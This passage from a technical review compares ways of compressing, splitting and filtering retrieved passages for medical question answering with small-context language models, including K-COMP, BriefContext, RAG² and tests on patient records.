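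A high BERTScore after compression is weak evidence of a good answer. With K-COMP, MedAlpaca had the highest BERTScore of the six readers on MedQuAD, slightly above GPT-4o's 85.49. But on a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave MedAlpaca's answers an average of 1.98 on that dataset, and gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.48. MedAlpaca averaged 1.99 on MASH-QA and 2.31 on BioASQ, and its three averages were about 0.2 to 0.35 points higher than with one raw passage. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, got between 3.55 and 4.23 with the same compressor.

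### What compression costs

Cho and Lee measured speed on MASH-QA with Llama-3-70B as the reader and a single server graphics card. Compressing the passages with K-COMP shortened the average prompt from 978 tokens to 198. The 3,226 test questions took 10,274 seconds, including 497 for compression, compared with 20,193 seconds with five raw passages. That is about 3.2 seconds per question instead of 6.3.

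One raw passage did as well as K-COMP on prompt length and running time. Its prompt averaged 195 tokens, and the test took 9,798 seconds. K-COMP is therefore no faster than a single passage, and a developer has to decide whether its better scores justify running a second model.

The time saved also depends on the size of the reader. K-COMP has to process all five passages, so that work moves from a 70-billion-parameter reader to a 2-billion-parameter model. With a 4-billion-parameter reader on a clinic laptop, the compressor would be about half the reader's size and would also have to write its summary token by token, so it might save no time. Both models would have to share the device's memory, or the software would have to load them in turn. The compressor also has a limited context window, which a long enough list of passages would overflow.

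### Which part of K-COMP helps

Cho and Lee repeated the test without giving the reader the term descriptions, so that it received only the summary. The table compares BERTScores.

| Reader and question set | One raw passage | Summary only | Summary and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca-13B, MedQuAD | 75.05 | 84.84 | 85.75 |
| MedAlpaca-13B, MASH-QA | 76.95 | 82.18 | 81.95 |
| MedAlpaca-13B, BioASQ | 76.86 | 84.53 | 84.88 |
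| Llama-3-8B, MedQuAD | 75.65 | 73.93 | 83.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, MASH-QA | 77.87 | 78.63 | 83.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, BioASQ | 82.53 | 80.75 | 86.61 |

The descriptions changed MedAlpaca's score by less than a point, so shortness again seems to do most of the work for this model.

The summary still beat a raw passage of about the same length by 5 to 10 points, possibly because it draws on five passages instead of one. Blank answers may also have contributed. If MedAlpaca left 6% to 12% of the questions unanswered with one raw passage, for example because some passages were much longer than average, that alone would produce the gap in BERTScore, but not all of the proportionally larger gap in UniEval.

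Llama-3-8B, by contrast, did worse with the summary alone than with one raw passage on two of the three sets, and adding the descriptions raised its score by 5 to 10 points. Cho and Lee suggest that the descriptions act as noise for medical models, which have already learned the terms, while general models need the descriptions. But Llama-3-70B, also a general model, gained only 0.5 to 2 points from them, so the large gain is specific to Llama-3-8B.

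That reader was the base version of Llama-3-8B, without instruction tuning, and the answers of such models depend a lot on prompt layout. K-COMP describes an X-ray as short-wavelength electromagnetic radiation, a fact that an 8-billion-parameter model has surely learned. The descriptions may have helped mainly by leading the model to write in the style of the reference answers, many of which explain a disease or a test. Replacing the descriptions with random ones, or with correct ones for unrelated terms, would test this.

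### A stronger reader used the full passages better

GPT-4o, the strongest reader in the study, scored higher with five uncompressed passages than with K-COMP on both UniEval and the GPT-4 grades for all three question sets.

| Question set | UniEval, five raw passages | UniEval, K-COMP | GPT-4 grade, five raw passages | GPT-4 grade, K-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQuAD | 64.98 | 63.16 | 4.73 | 4.48 |
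| MASH-QA | 64.81 | 64.06 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| BioASQ | 66.15 | 64.38 | 4.53 | 4.20 |

K-COMP did better only on BERTScore, by one to two points. On MASH-QA and BioASQ, GPT-4o also got a better grade with one raw passage than with K-COMP. Its grades with RECOMP were lower still, between 3.58 and 4.15. The summaries evidently left out details that GPT-4o could use, and the noise in the full passages did it little harm.

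K-COMP was not always the best method for the other large readers either. Cho and Lee also tried RAPTOR, which groups passages, summarises the groups repeatedly and searches the resulting tree of summaries. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, RAPTOR beat K-COMP on UniEval by 5 to 9 points on all three sets, although K-COMP had the higher BERTScore on two of them. Compression thus most clearly helps readers that handle long prompts badly, and mainly lowers cost for those that handle them well.

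### Later compressors

Newer compressors are designed to lose less of the answer. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, trained 770-million-parameter summarisers on noisy documents. Kim replaced the right answer with a wrong one in some of the documents that contained it. GPT-3.5 then wrote a target summary from only the correct documents, and the compressor was trained to produce the same summary from the full mixture.

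Kim also measured how often the answer survived compression, using questions for which at least one retrieved document contained it. On Natural Questions, RECOMP's summaries still contained the answer 50% of the time. Kim's summaries, which were about 6% of the original length, contained it 64% to 67% of the time. LongLLMLingua, a version of LLMLingua that uses the question, preserved the answer 63% of the time but kept more than half of the text. Training on false documents made only a small difference to accuracy, raising the reader's exact-match score from 47.7% to 49.1% with one correct and one false document.

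Selecting whole sentences from a passage is much faster than rewriting it. In *EnComp*, Do, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 395 million parameters to estimate how much harder a question would become without a given sentence. The model scores all the sentences of a passage at once and keeps the most important in their original order. Compressing 20 passages took about 0.045 seconds and less than 2 gigabytes of memory, while RECOMP's abstractive compressor took more than a second.

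Do and colleagues compared nine compressors with uncompressed text on five sets of general-knowledge questions. With Llama-3.1-8B answering, the average exact-match score was 32.5% with all 20 passages and 32.8% with EnComp, which kept 12% to 20% of the text. The other eight compressors averaged between 25.8% and 31.4%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the average was 37.3% with uncompressed text and 37.0% with EnComp. Both models can easily fit 20 passages in their context windows, so these tests show that good compression can preserve accuracy, but not that it can raise it much.

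Soft compression replaces readable text with vectors. In *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026) turned each document into a sequence of vectors one sixteenth as long, which the reader model processes in place of tokens. Software can compute the vectors for the whole library in advance. A 221-token passage would become 13 vectors, so 32 passages would take up 416 positions and fit even in a 2,048-token window.

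Guo and colleagues trained the compressor together with the reader, Mistral-7B. They first trained the model to imitate a version of itself that read uncompressed passages, using questions that version got right, and then rewarded correct answers on questions it got wrong. On five sets of general-knowledge questions, the compressed system scored more than two points higher on average than the original model with full documents. The original model had not had this training, so some of the gain may come from practice on the task. A hospital would have to retrain its medical model to use the method, and staff could not inspect the compressed vectors for a missing warning.

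Yu, Zhong and Zou (2026), in *RAGOCR*, tested compression on medical questions. They converted 15 retrieved documents per question into images, because a page of text can take fewer tokens as an image than as words. A 2-billion-parameter compressor then chose a resolution for each image, higher for documents that seemed relevant. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that accepts images, answered the questions, which came from the same five sources as MIRAGE.

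Converting the documents from plain text to compressed pictures reduced them from 17,914 tokens to 2,284, and average accuracy rose from 44.6% to about 62%. With the same reader, Provence, which prunes sentences, reached 58.5% with 3,036 tokens, and LongLLMLingua reached 53.7% with 8,813.

Yu and colleagues did not test the reader without documents. On MedQA, it scored 36.1% with the raw text and 69.2% with the compressed pictures. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a text model of the same family and size, on the English version of MedQA. It scored 67.1% with two solved sample questions in the prompt and no retrieved documents. The models and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that the raw text greatly lowered the reader's accuracy and that compression may have done little more than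 restore it. Overflow did not cause the drop, because the reader's context window is many times larger than 17,914 tokens.

| Source | Form of compression | Readers tested | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Deleting predictable tokens | GPT-3.5, Claude | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Choosing sentences or writing a summary | Flan-UL2 (20B) | No |
| Cho and Lee | Summary with term descriptions | Six, including MedAlpaca-13B and Meditron-70B | Yes |
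| Kim | Summary trained on noisy documents | Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Do and colleagues | Choosing sentences | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and two commercial models | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Vectors instead of text | Mistral-7B | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Pictures of text | Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes |

Only Cho and Lee used medical models as readers, and of their two, only MedAlpaca has a 2,048-token window.

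### Rewriting by a larger model

A developer can also have a larger model rewrite the passages. Ferrazzi and colleagues did this while preparing explanations of medical exam questions. For each question, their system found the five closest sections in a medical collection drawn from Wikipedia, and Qwen3-32B rewrote them to remove repetition and irrelevant material. The same model then used the rewritten text and the correct answer to write a step-by-step explanation. This produced more than 500,000 explanations in English, Italian and Spanish.

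Smaller models did better when the prompt included two of these explanations for similar questions. MedGemma-4B gained 6.8 points on average and Llama3-8B gained 6.2, compared with prompts that showed the same two questions and their answers but no explanations. These gains don't show that rewriting the passages helped, because Ferrazzi and colleagues did not compare explanations made from rewritten text with explanations made from the original. A practical advantage is that the large model's work is done once, in advance, so the hospital needs only the small model when a question arrives.

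Summarising in advance is harder when the summary depends on the question. A large model outside the hospital would need the question to write the summary, and the question may contain details about the patient. The model could probably also answer the question itself, so there may be little reason to pass its summary to a weaker model.

Cho and Lee's comparison suggests that a small compressor can condense passages nearly as well as a much larger model. They had GPT-4o choose the best of four question-based texts, including K-COMP's and summaries by the much larger GPT-4o-mini. It chose K-COMP's for 710 of the 1,554 MedQuAD questions and GPT-4o-mini's for 504. GPT-4o-mini was slightly ahead on MASH-QA and BioASQ. But GPT-4o judged only which text was more relevant and informative, and no reader model answered questions from GPT-4o-mini's summaries. Map-reduce methods, covered in the next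 section, have the reader model itself condense the passages in groups.

### What a summary can lose or invent

A summary can be fluent and relevant and still change the medical advice. Cho and Lee's meningococcal vaccine example shows several ways this can happen. According to one retrieved passage, adults aged 55 or younger should preferably get a conjugate vaccine, but adults over 55 should get the older polysaccharide vaccine because the safety and efficacy of conjugate vaccines had "not been established" in that age group.

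K-COMP's summary gives "safety concerns in older adults" as the reason, which misrepresents a lack of evidence as evidence of harm. It also recommends the polysaccharide vaccine for people "55 years and older", which wrongly includes 55-year-olds. LLMLingua's output keeps the word "established" but drops "not been".

The worst error is in RECOMP's summary, which lists people in high-risk groups among those who should not get the vaccine. K-COMP's summary of the same passages recommends the vaccine for adolescents and young adults in such groups. RECOMP received the question as input, and the question was who should not be vaccinated. A compressor that generates an answer to such a question may produce a list of people even when the passages contain no such list.

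Losing one qualifier during compression can affect a patient's treatment, as an invented example shows. Suppose a guideline passage reads, "In patients already taking metformin, halve the dose when the eGFR falls below 45 and stop it below 30. Do not start metformin below 30." A compressor shortens this to "Halve the metformin dose when the eGFR falls below 45." A doctor then asks about starting the drug in a woman with an eGFR of 27. Because 27 is below 45, the model recommends starting at half the usual dose, when she should not get the drug at all.

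An automatic faithfulness check could miss this error unless it compares the answer with the original passage, because the answer agrees with the text that the model received. A citation to the guideline would also make the advice look well supported, and the doctor would have to open the guideline to find that it does not contain the advice. If the summary merges five passages, the system may not be able to identify which of them supports a given sentence.

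Selecting whole sentences keeps the original wording and makes citations easier to trace. But it can still drop the sentence with the warning.

None of these researchers measured how often a compressor preserves doses, thresholds and negations. Kim's survival test could be adapted to measure this by checking whether each number and each "not" in the relevant sentence reaches the model.

Cho and Lee did no human evaluation of K-COMP because they lacked the time and medical expertise it required. They argue that UniEval and the GPT-4 grades agree well enough to suggest that human graders would agree too. But an expert might have caught a problem in one of the examples they present as a success, an answer about diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis by X-ray. The answer begins with changes in the "axial skeleton", meaning the skull, spine and ribs, whereas rheumatoid arthritis mainly damages the joints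 of the hands and feet, and in the spine it mostly affects the neck. Cho and Lee describe K-COMP as not yet suitable for direct use in medicine.

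## Tests of splitting and filtering the passages

Unlike compression, which rewrites or trims the retrieved text, splitting and filtering leave its wording alone and change how much of it the reader model receives at once. Splitting, or map-reduce, divides the passages among several prompts, queries the model on each group (the map step) and then has the model merge the partial answers (the reduce step). Filtering discards some passages and gives the reader model the rest. Either method could make a long list of passages fit within a 2,048-token window, but almost all the tests used models with larger windows.

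### How BriefContext works

Zhang and colleagues designed BriefContext, a map-reduce method for medical questions, because models can overlook a document in the middle of a prompt, as their experiments with a moving abstract had shown. The journal version, *Leveraging long context in retrieval augmented language models for medical question answering*, stresses that the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a hospital could use it with a model it already has. It has four steps:

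1. The MedCPT retriever searches PubMed abstracts and textbooks and returns the top-k passages (16 in the main test).
2. BM25 ranks the same passages again, and the software compares the two rankings. If they agree, it puts all the passages into one ordinary prompt. If they disagree, it predicts that the key document is buried below third place and goes on to the next step.
3. The software divides the passages into parts. For each part, the model extracts the information relevant to the question.
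4. The model receives the question and the extracts, with an instruction to ignore empty ones, and writes the answer.

Step 2 measures agreement as the number of passages in both lists divided by the number in at least one, with a threshold of 0.2. If the software compares the top three passages of each ranking, one shared passage gives an agreement of 1/5, or 0.2, and two give 2/4, or 0.5.

With 16 passages in four parts, the model runs five times, four times to extract and once to merge. If each passage has 195 tokens and the instructions and question take 250, as in the worked example in the first section, a single prompt would have 3,370 tokens. That is too many for a 2,048-token window, but the prompt for each of the four parts has only 1,030. If each extract is 100 tokens long, the merging prompt has 650. The five calls therefore read 4,770 tokens, 42% more than the single prompt, and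 the model also writes 400 tokens of extracts. Longer passages need more calls. Only two 512-token passages fit in the same window, so 16 would take eight calls to extract and one to merge.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that BriefContext uses about 10% more tokens than an ordinary prompt. Their formula omits the merging call's input tokens, and the increase they measured was much larger. With eight documents per question, BriefContext used an average of 5,496.5 input tokens and 247.5 output tokens, compared with 3,066.0 and 183.0 for an ordinary prompt, an increase of 79% in input and 35% in output.

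On a server, the extraction calls can run at the same time. A clinic laptop would probably run them one after another, so the doctor would wait for all five. The shorter prompts would need less memory, though. A model like Meditron-7B uses about half a megabyte per token, so a prompt of 3,370 tokens takes about 1.8 gigabytes and one of 1,030 takes about 0.5.

### Accuracy with four readers

Zhang and colleagues tested BriefContext on three of MIRAGE's question sets, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and BioASQ. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

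| Reader | Window (tokens) | Ordinary RAG | BriefContext | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 4,096 | 55.81 | 66.47 | 10.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8,192 | 76.75 | 79.03 | 2.28 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 32,768 | 70.52 | 72.20 | 1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,384 | 69.19 | 72.51 | 3.32 |

The gain on Llama-2-70B is several times larger than the others, and the model's small context window is a likely reason. The scores for ordinary RAG come from published MIRAGE results, not new runs. The Llama-2 score exactly matches the average of the three that Xiong and colleagues reported, and they gave the model 32 passages, far more than its window holds. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' token counts, even 16 documents in one prompt would take about 6,000 tokens. With four documents per part, each prompt would have only about 1,500 tokens, so BriefContext let Llama-2 process all 16 documents.

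Lost text may not be the whole explanation. On PubMedQA, the right abstract usually ranked first, so it would have stayed in the prompt if the software cut the list from the end. But Llama-2 scored only 50.4% on that set with ordinary RAG, compared with 67.6% for Mixtral. Perhaps the software cut the prompt elsewhere, or Llama-2 performs poorly when its context window is full. Splitting would help in both cases, but so might giving the model fewer passages. Testing four to eight passages in a single prompt would show whether splitting is worth the extra model calls.

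The compared systems also used different retrieval, not just different numbers of prompts. Xiong and colleagues searched a larger library with four combined retrievers, while BriefContext searched part of it with MedCPT. The GPT-3.5 baseline of 69.19% is also puzzling, because Xiong and colleagues' main scores for that model on the three sets average 71.91%. Against that average, the gain shrinks from 3.32 points to 0.60. Mixtral's gain may be partly chance, since the standard errors of its three scores combine to about 0.9 points for the average. Splitting therefore helped by a few points at most where the window had plenty of room.

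The three open models in the test all have more than 45 billion parameters, and none has medical training. Zhang and colleagues did not test a small medical model.

### Expert ratings, conflicting extracts and the burial check

Zhang and colleagues also had three medical experts help write 48 open questions in their own specialties and compare BriefContext's answers with those of ordinary RAG. They judged BriefContext's answers better for 14 questions (29.2%), worse for 6 (12.5%) and tied for 28. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 in either direction would occur about 12% of the time. The paper credits the human evaluation to three of its own authors, so an independent panel would be more convincing.

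When the passages are split, the parts can lead to different answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts in a fifth of the PubMedQA questions and found that the final answer was correct in 74.7% of the cases. Always answering yes gives 55.2%, so the merging step does seem to be useful.

These conflicts are easier to resolve than many that a clinic would face. Each PubMedQA question has one source abstract, so the other parts contain only related studies, and the model mainly has to choose the most direct extract. When an old guideline contradicts a new one, the model needs their dates, which it can use in the merging step only if the extracts include them.

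Zhang and colleagues tested the burial check on PubMedQA and BioASQ questions, whose key documents are known. The check caught 92.61% of the cases in which the key document ranked below third (its recall), but only 50.18% of its warnings were right (its precision). This trade-off is reasonable because a false alarm only adds some calls, while a missed case leaves the answer buried.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the check could save up to 35% of the extra cost. If that means it sends 65% of questions to be split, its recall and precision imply that the key document was buried for about 35% of all questions and that the check missed this for just under 3% of them. But the check predicts only the document's position. A developer with a 2,048-token model would also have to count tokens, because a prompt can exceed the limit even when the best passage comes first.

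### Splitting with small models

The closest evidence on small models comes from summarisation. In *Divide and summarize*, Bailly, Saubin and colleagues (2025) tested five general-purpose models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters. The models summarised each text either whole or one paragraph at a time, merging the paragraph summaries in a final call.

GPT-4o wrote the test texts so that each paragraph was about one known fact. The texts had 6, 9 or 12 paragraphs of 5, 10 or 15 sentences, with 30 texts for each combination, or 270 in all. A summary's score was the fraction of the text's facts that it kept. The longest texts had about 6,000 tokens and the models could handle about 8,000, so overflow did not affect the results.

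Splitting worked at least as well as processing the whole text, and it kept more facts from the beginning and middle. With splitting, the small models performed about as well as GPT-4o did on whole texts. Bailly and colleagues also had the small models summarise 587 research articles averaging about 4,400 tokens. Splitting again did at least as well, measured by the summaries' similarity to the articles' abstracts.

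These results show that models of this size can carry out both steps of map-reduce, and that splitting can help even when the text fits in the window. But the test rewarded summaries that kept a fact from every paragraph and had no penalty for length, which favours any method that writes longer summaries. To answer a question, the model instead has to extract one or two facts and return nothing for the rest of the text.

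If only one of 16 passages is useful, three of the four parts contain nothing but noise. Let e be the chance that the model extracts something misleading from such a part. The chance that at least one misleading extract reaches the merging step is

1 − (1 − e)³

which is 27% if e is 10% and 66% if e is 30%. Large models may keep e low, since the map step needs the kind of refusal that Llama-3-70B gave to nearly all BioASQ questions when Ngo and colleagues supplied only irrelevant documents. Small models may do worse, as Phi-3.5's overconfidence with irrelevant text suggests. The value of e for a small medical model is unknown.

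### A filter trained on the reader's confidence

A passage that matches the question well can still be useless or misleading, so a filter checks each passage again before the reader model writes its answer. The filter can be a small trained classifier or the reader model itself. A cutoff on the retriever's similarity score takes the least compute of any filter, but it failed in a study that a later section covers.

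Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, trained a classifier with 770 million parameters as part of a system called RAG². To make training examples, they had the reader model answer exam questions with and without a retrieved passage. A passage that turned a wrong answer into a right one was clearly helpful. But often the answer was right or wrong either way, so they also measured whether the passage made the model more confident in its rationale, the step-by-step explanation it writes before answering:

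PPL(without the passage) − PPL(with the passage) ≥ τ

PPL is the perplexity of the whole rationale, averaged over its tokens, and it falls as the model becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues set τ so that only the largest quarter of the differences passed.

Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence is an imperfect guide. Labels based on it could favour passages that agree with what the model learned in training over a new guideline that contradicts it. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead used experts' judgements as labels for a filter discussed later.

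RAG² also searches with a rationale written by the reader model instead of with the question. It takes equal numbers of passages from PubMed abstracts, full-text papers, textbooks and guidelines, so that the larger collections do not crowd out the guidelines. Compared with the same models without retrieval, the complete system raised average accuracy on three sets of exam questions from 60.2% to 66.3% for Llama-3-8B, from 68.6% to 72.4% for Meerkat-7B, a medical model, and from 86.0% to 86.9% for GPT-4o.

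To isolate the filter, Sohn and colleagues searched with the original question and gave Llama-3-8B at most one passage. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Text given to Llama-3-8B | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 57.7 | 53.5 |
| Top passage, unfiltered | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| Top passage, if GPT-4o accepts it | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| Top passage, if the RAG² filter accepts it | 58.6 | 55.8 |

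With a single passage, the filter determines whether the model answers with the passage or from its parametric knowledge alone. Filtering more than recovered the loss from the unfiltered passage. Compared with using no passage, it gained 2.3 points on MedMCQA but only 0.9 on MedQA, a difference of about 11 questions that could be due to chance. The filter did as well as GPT-4o at choosing passages, and a hospital could run it on its own computers.

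Most of the complete system's gain came from searching with a rationale. With the best number of passages, this search improved Llama-3-8B's MedQA accuracy by up to 5.7 points, and adding the filter brought the gain to 6.9 points. Meerkat's gains were 3.4 and 4.4 points.

Meerkat is the closest in these tests to a medical model with a small window. Its developers fine-tuned it on prompts of at most 2K tokens, although its parent model, Mistral-7B, can handle longer ones. As Sohn and colleagues added passages, Meerkat's accuracy peaked and then fell, while Llama-3-8B's generally kept rising. They suggest that the length of Meerkat's training prompts explains the difference. Fine-tuning on short examples is also one possible cause of MedAlpaca's collapse with five passages. Meerkat's decline makes this more plausible, though Meerkat did not collapse.

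Filtering the passages corrected Meerkat's answer to a question about a 62-year-old man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that narrows the airways. He was still short of breath after treatment, and his oxygen level was 80%. Without passages, Meerkat chose to put a breathing tube into his windpipe. With a retrieved passage about tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest squeezes the lungs and heart, it chose to put a needle into his chest. The passage was medically accurate, so a fact-checker would have passed it. After the filter removed that passage, Meerkat used one about COPD and correctly chose a breathing mask that pushes air into the lungs.

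### A filter modelled on differential diagnosis

Doctors often diagnose a patient by listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms and looking for findings that rule each one out. *FIND* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to filter retrieved documents. The reader model, Qwen2.5-7B, checks each document for conflicts between the patient's details and the disease described, and keeps the document only if it supports the diagnosis. The filter needs no training, but the model has to run once per document.

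FIND also decides whether to search at all. A small classifier labels each sentence of the patient's record as critical to the diagnosis, useful for searching or unimportant. If n sentences include a critical ones, b useful ones and c unimportant ones, the record's score is

(α × a + β × b + γ × c) / (α × n)

where α, β and γ are the weights of the three labels. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, a ten-sentence record with four critical and two useful sentences would score 0.5. The model diagnoses high-scoring cases without searching. For the lowest-scoring ones, the system searches and also warns that the record may contain too little information.

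Jia and colleagues tested FIND on three sets of Chinese patient records, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's diagnoses that were correct with the share of the doctors' diagnoses that the model found. The table shows results on the set they used to test each component.

| System | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval | 48.82 |
| FIND | 50.88 |
| FIND without the document filter | 49.85 |
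| FIND searching for every case | 48.07 |

The filter raised FIND's score by about one point, and letting FIND skip the search for some cases raised it by nearly three. When FIND searched for every case, it scored slightly below the model without retrieval, even with the filter on. Jia and colleagues think that the unfiltered documents made reasoning harder and the prompt more likely to exceed the input limit.

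They also ran RAG² on the same records with the same reader, and it scored lower than the model without retrieval on all three sets, with 45.69% on the set in the table. Their test differed from the original because they replaced the classifier with a smaller Chinese one and the task was open diagnosis instead of multiple choice. Still, a filter that works on exam questions may not work on patient records without further development.

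### Map-reduce as a filter

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, used map-reduce to choose pages rather than to write partial answers. Their system, MedVRAG, searches images of about 350,000 pages from medical papers and takes the best 2,000. The summaries of these pages, at about 120 tokens each, total about 240,000 tokens, but the 30-billion-parameter filtering model has a 32K window. The system therefore splits the summaries among eight calls, each of which selects 25 pages. A ninth call ranks these 200 pages and keeps 100. A 32-billion-parameter reader that accepts images then gets the ten best pages and the twenty best summaries, and it can search again up to twice.

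MedVRAG averaged 78.6% on four question sets, compared with 72.8% for the same reader without retrieval. Every version with retrieval used the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. One pass took about 3.8 seconds on four server graphics cards, and the reader's call took 12.1 seconds.

Chen and colleagues found that the first search retrieved 89.4% of the relevant evidence on MedQA and that 72.4% remained after filtering, so the filter discarded about a fifth of what the search had found. The system answered 20.6% of the questions wrong, and a dropped relevant page was the main cause of 19.7% of those errors, or about 4% of all questions. A single rater assigned the causes, so these shares are approximate. The filter may lose some of this evidence because it works from summaries, and a 120-token summary of a page with a dosing table is unlikely to include every threshold.

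### Costs and errors compared

| Method | Model calls before the final answer | What the reader gets for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| BriefContext, 16 passages in four parts | 4 by the reader | Extracts from all the passages |
| RAG² filter, 16 passages | 16 by a 770-million-parameter classifier | Accepted passages, unchanged |
| FIND filter, 16 documents | 16 by the reader | Accepted documents, unchanged |
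| MedVRAG filter, 2,000 pages | 9 by a 30-billion-parameter model | Ten pages and twenty summaries |

The RAG² filter needs the least computation of these on a small device, though it takes one more call to the reader to write the search rationale. Using the reader as the filter can take more input tokens than splitting. With 195-token passages and 250 tokens of instructions and question, judging 16 passages separately would take 7,120 input tokens, compared with 4,770 for all of BriefContext's calls. However, the reader would write only a word or so for each judgement, while BriefContext has to write out its extracts.

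Splitting can guarantee that every extraction prompt fits, because the developer chooses the size of the parts. A filter can guarantee this only if the developer also limits the number of passages. For example, if the filter accepts 12 of 16 passages, the prompt still overflows a 2,048-token window.

A filter is more likely to remove needed evidence when an answer depends on several passages. MedVRAG's filter kept roughly 81% of the evidence. If a filter kept each useful passage 81% of the time and its errors were independent, it would lose needed evidence for 19% of the questions that depend on one passage and 34% of those that depend on two.

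Filters that judge passages one at a time can also reject passages that are useful only in combination, a weakness Sohn and colleagues acknowledge in RAG². For example, a doctor might ask whether the woman with an eGFR of 27 can take a certain combination tablet. One passage lists metformin among the tablet's ingredients, and another forbids starting metformin at an eGFR below 30. Neither passage answers the question alone, so a filter could reject both. Splitting has a similar problem if the two passages land in different parts, because the model may not extract either fact without seeing the other.

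When a filter wrongly rejects a passage, the model writing the answer cannot tell that it existed. If the filter rejects every passage, the model answers from what it learned in training, and the doctor may assume that the answer rests on a guideline. In a map-reduce system, a misleading extract still reaches the merging prompt, where the model can weigh it against the others. Developers could make a filter's mistakes easier to find by showing the rejected passages below the answer and stating when the filter accepted none.

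## Tests on patients' own records

Many clinical questions are about one patient and require searching that patient's chart. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's latest eGFR. The chart may hold a value of 48 from two years ago, repeated in later notes because staff copied old text forward, and a value of 27 from last week, which appears once, in a laboratory table. A search for "eGFR" would return mostly passages with the 48. A filter that removes irrelevant or false text would keep these passages, because they are about the right patient and the right test, and the value was correct when first recorded.

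### Noise in a chart

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) describe electronic health records as long, noisy and often redundant. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy in the records of 10,000 patients at University Medicine Essen, a German hospital. Removing duplicates eliminated a median of 33.5% of each patient's documents. After that, the median patient still had 52 documents, and the top 1% had at least 937.

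Sorting by date can miss the latest eGFR because the dates are unreliable. When Çinar-Koraş and colleagues compared the date the hospital's system gave a document with the date in its text, the two matched to the day for at most 58.8% of documents and differed by more than a day for 36.5%. Splitting a table into passages can also separate a number from the heading that gives its date. Some questions, such as whether her kidney function has fallen since last year, need at least two entries from different dates.

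Charts make retrieval easier to study in one respect, because a model cannot have learned a private patient's results in training and its parametric knowledge hardly matters. Ali, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model answered only 6.4% of questions about patients correctly without their notes. Added passages can therefore turn few correct answers into wrong ones, and the harm from noise is instead the difference in accuracy between giving a model only the relevant notes and giving it the whole record.

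### The whole record or retrieved parts

AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, using four sets of questions about hospital records from MIMIC, a public collection with patients' identities removed. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model called QwQ, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model built on the 7B Qwen. In two of the sets, the answer is a phrase in a single note, and the records average 4K to 6K tokens. Records in the third set, EHR-DS-QA, average 46K tokens and reach 131K, and the answer is usually in one note. Records in the fourth, EHRNoteQA, average 9K tokens and reach 39K, and the answers often combine information from several discharge summaries.

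For retrieval, they cut the notes into 512-token passages, combined word matching with vector search, reranked the results and put the chosen passages in date order. They gave the model either 5 to 15 passages or the whole notes that the top 3 to 7 passages came from. The table shows correctness grades on a 0–100 scale for records longer than 8K tokens.

| Reader and question set | Relevant notes only | Full record | 5 to 15 passages | Whole notes for 3 to 7 passages |
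|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, EHRNoteQA | 72.4 | 66.9 | 58.1–64.0 | 65.5–72.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, EHRNoteQA | 66.9 | 70.7 | 59.9–61.0 | 70.1–70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, EHRNoteQA | 74.2 | 62.5 | 60.4–73.5 | 67.5–72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EHR-DS-QA | 58.6 | 54.3 | 54.2–59.3 | 50.7–53.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, EHR-DS-QA | 56.5 | 50.3 | 57.6–62.0 | 48.5–56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, EHR-DS-QA | 51.9 | 50.3 | 55.7–60.5 | 51.2–55.1 |

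In five of the six rows, models scored 2 to 12 points lower with the full record than with only the relevant notes. Qwen2.5-32B had the largest loss, on EHRNoteQA. The longest record in that set has 39K tokens and fits in the model's 128K window, so the loss came from noise rather than overflow.

Retrieval helped most when one note held the answer. On EHR-DS-QA, short passages matched or beat the full record for every reader. On EHRNoteQA, short passages scored 3 to 11 points below the full record for both 7B models, and using whole notes closed most or all of that gap. A 512-token piece of a discharge summary may not show which admission it came from, and this matters when the question compares admissions.

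AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that retrieval outperforms using the full record. Their significance test favours retrieval because it compares the full record with each model's best retrieval setting, chosen on the same questions. The grader, Qwen2.5-32B, was practically the same model as one of the readers.

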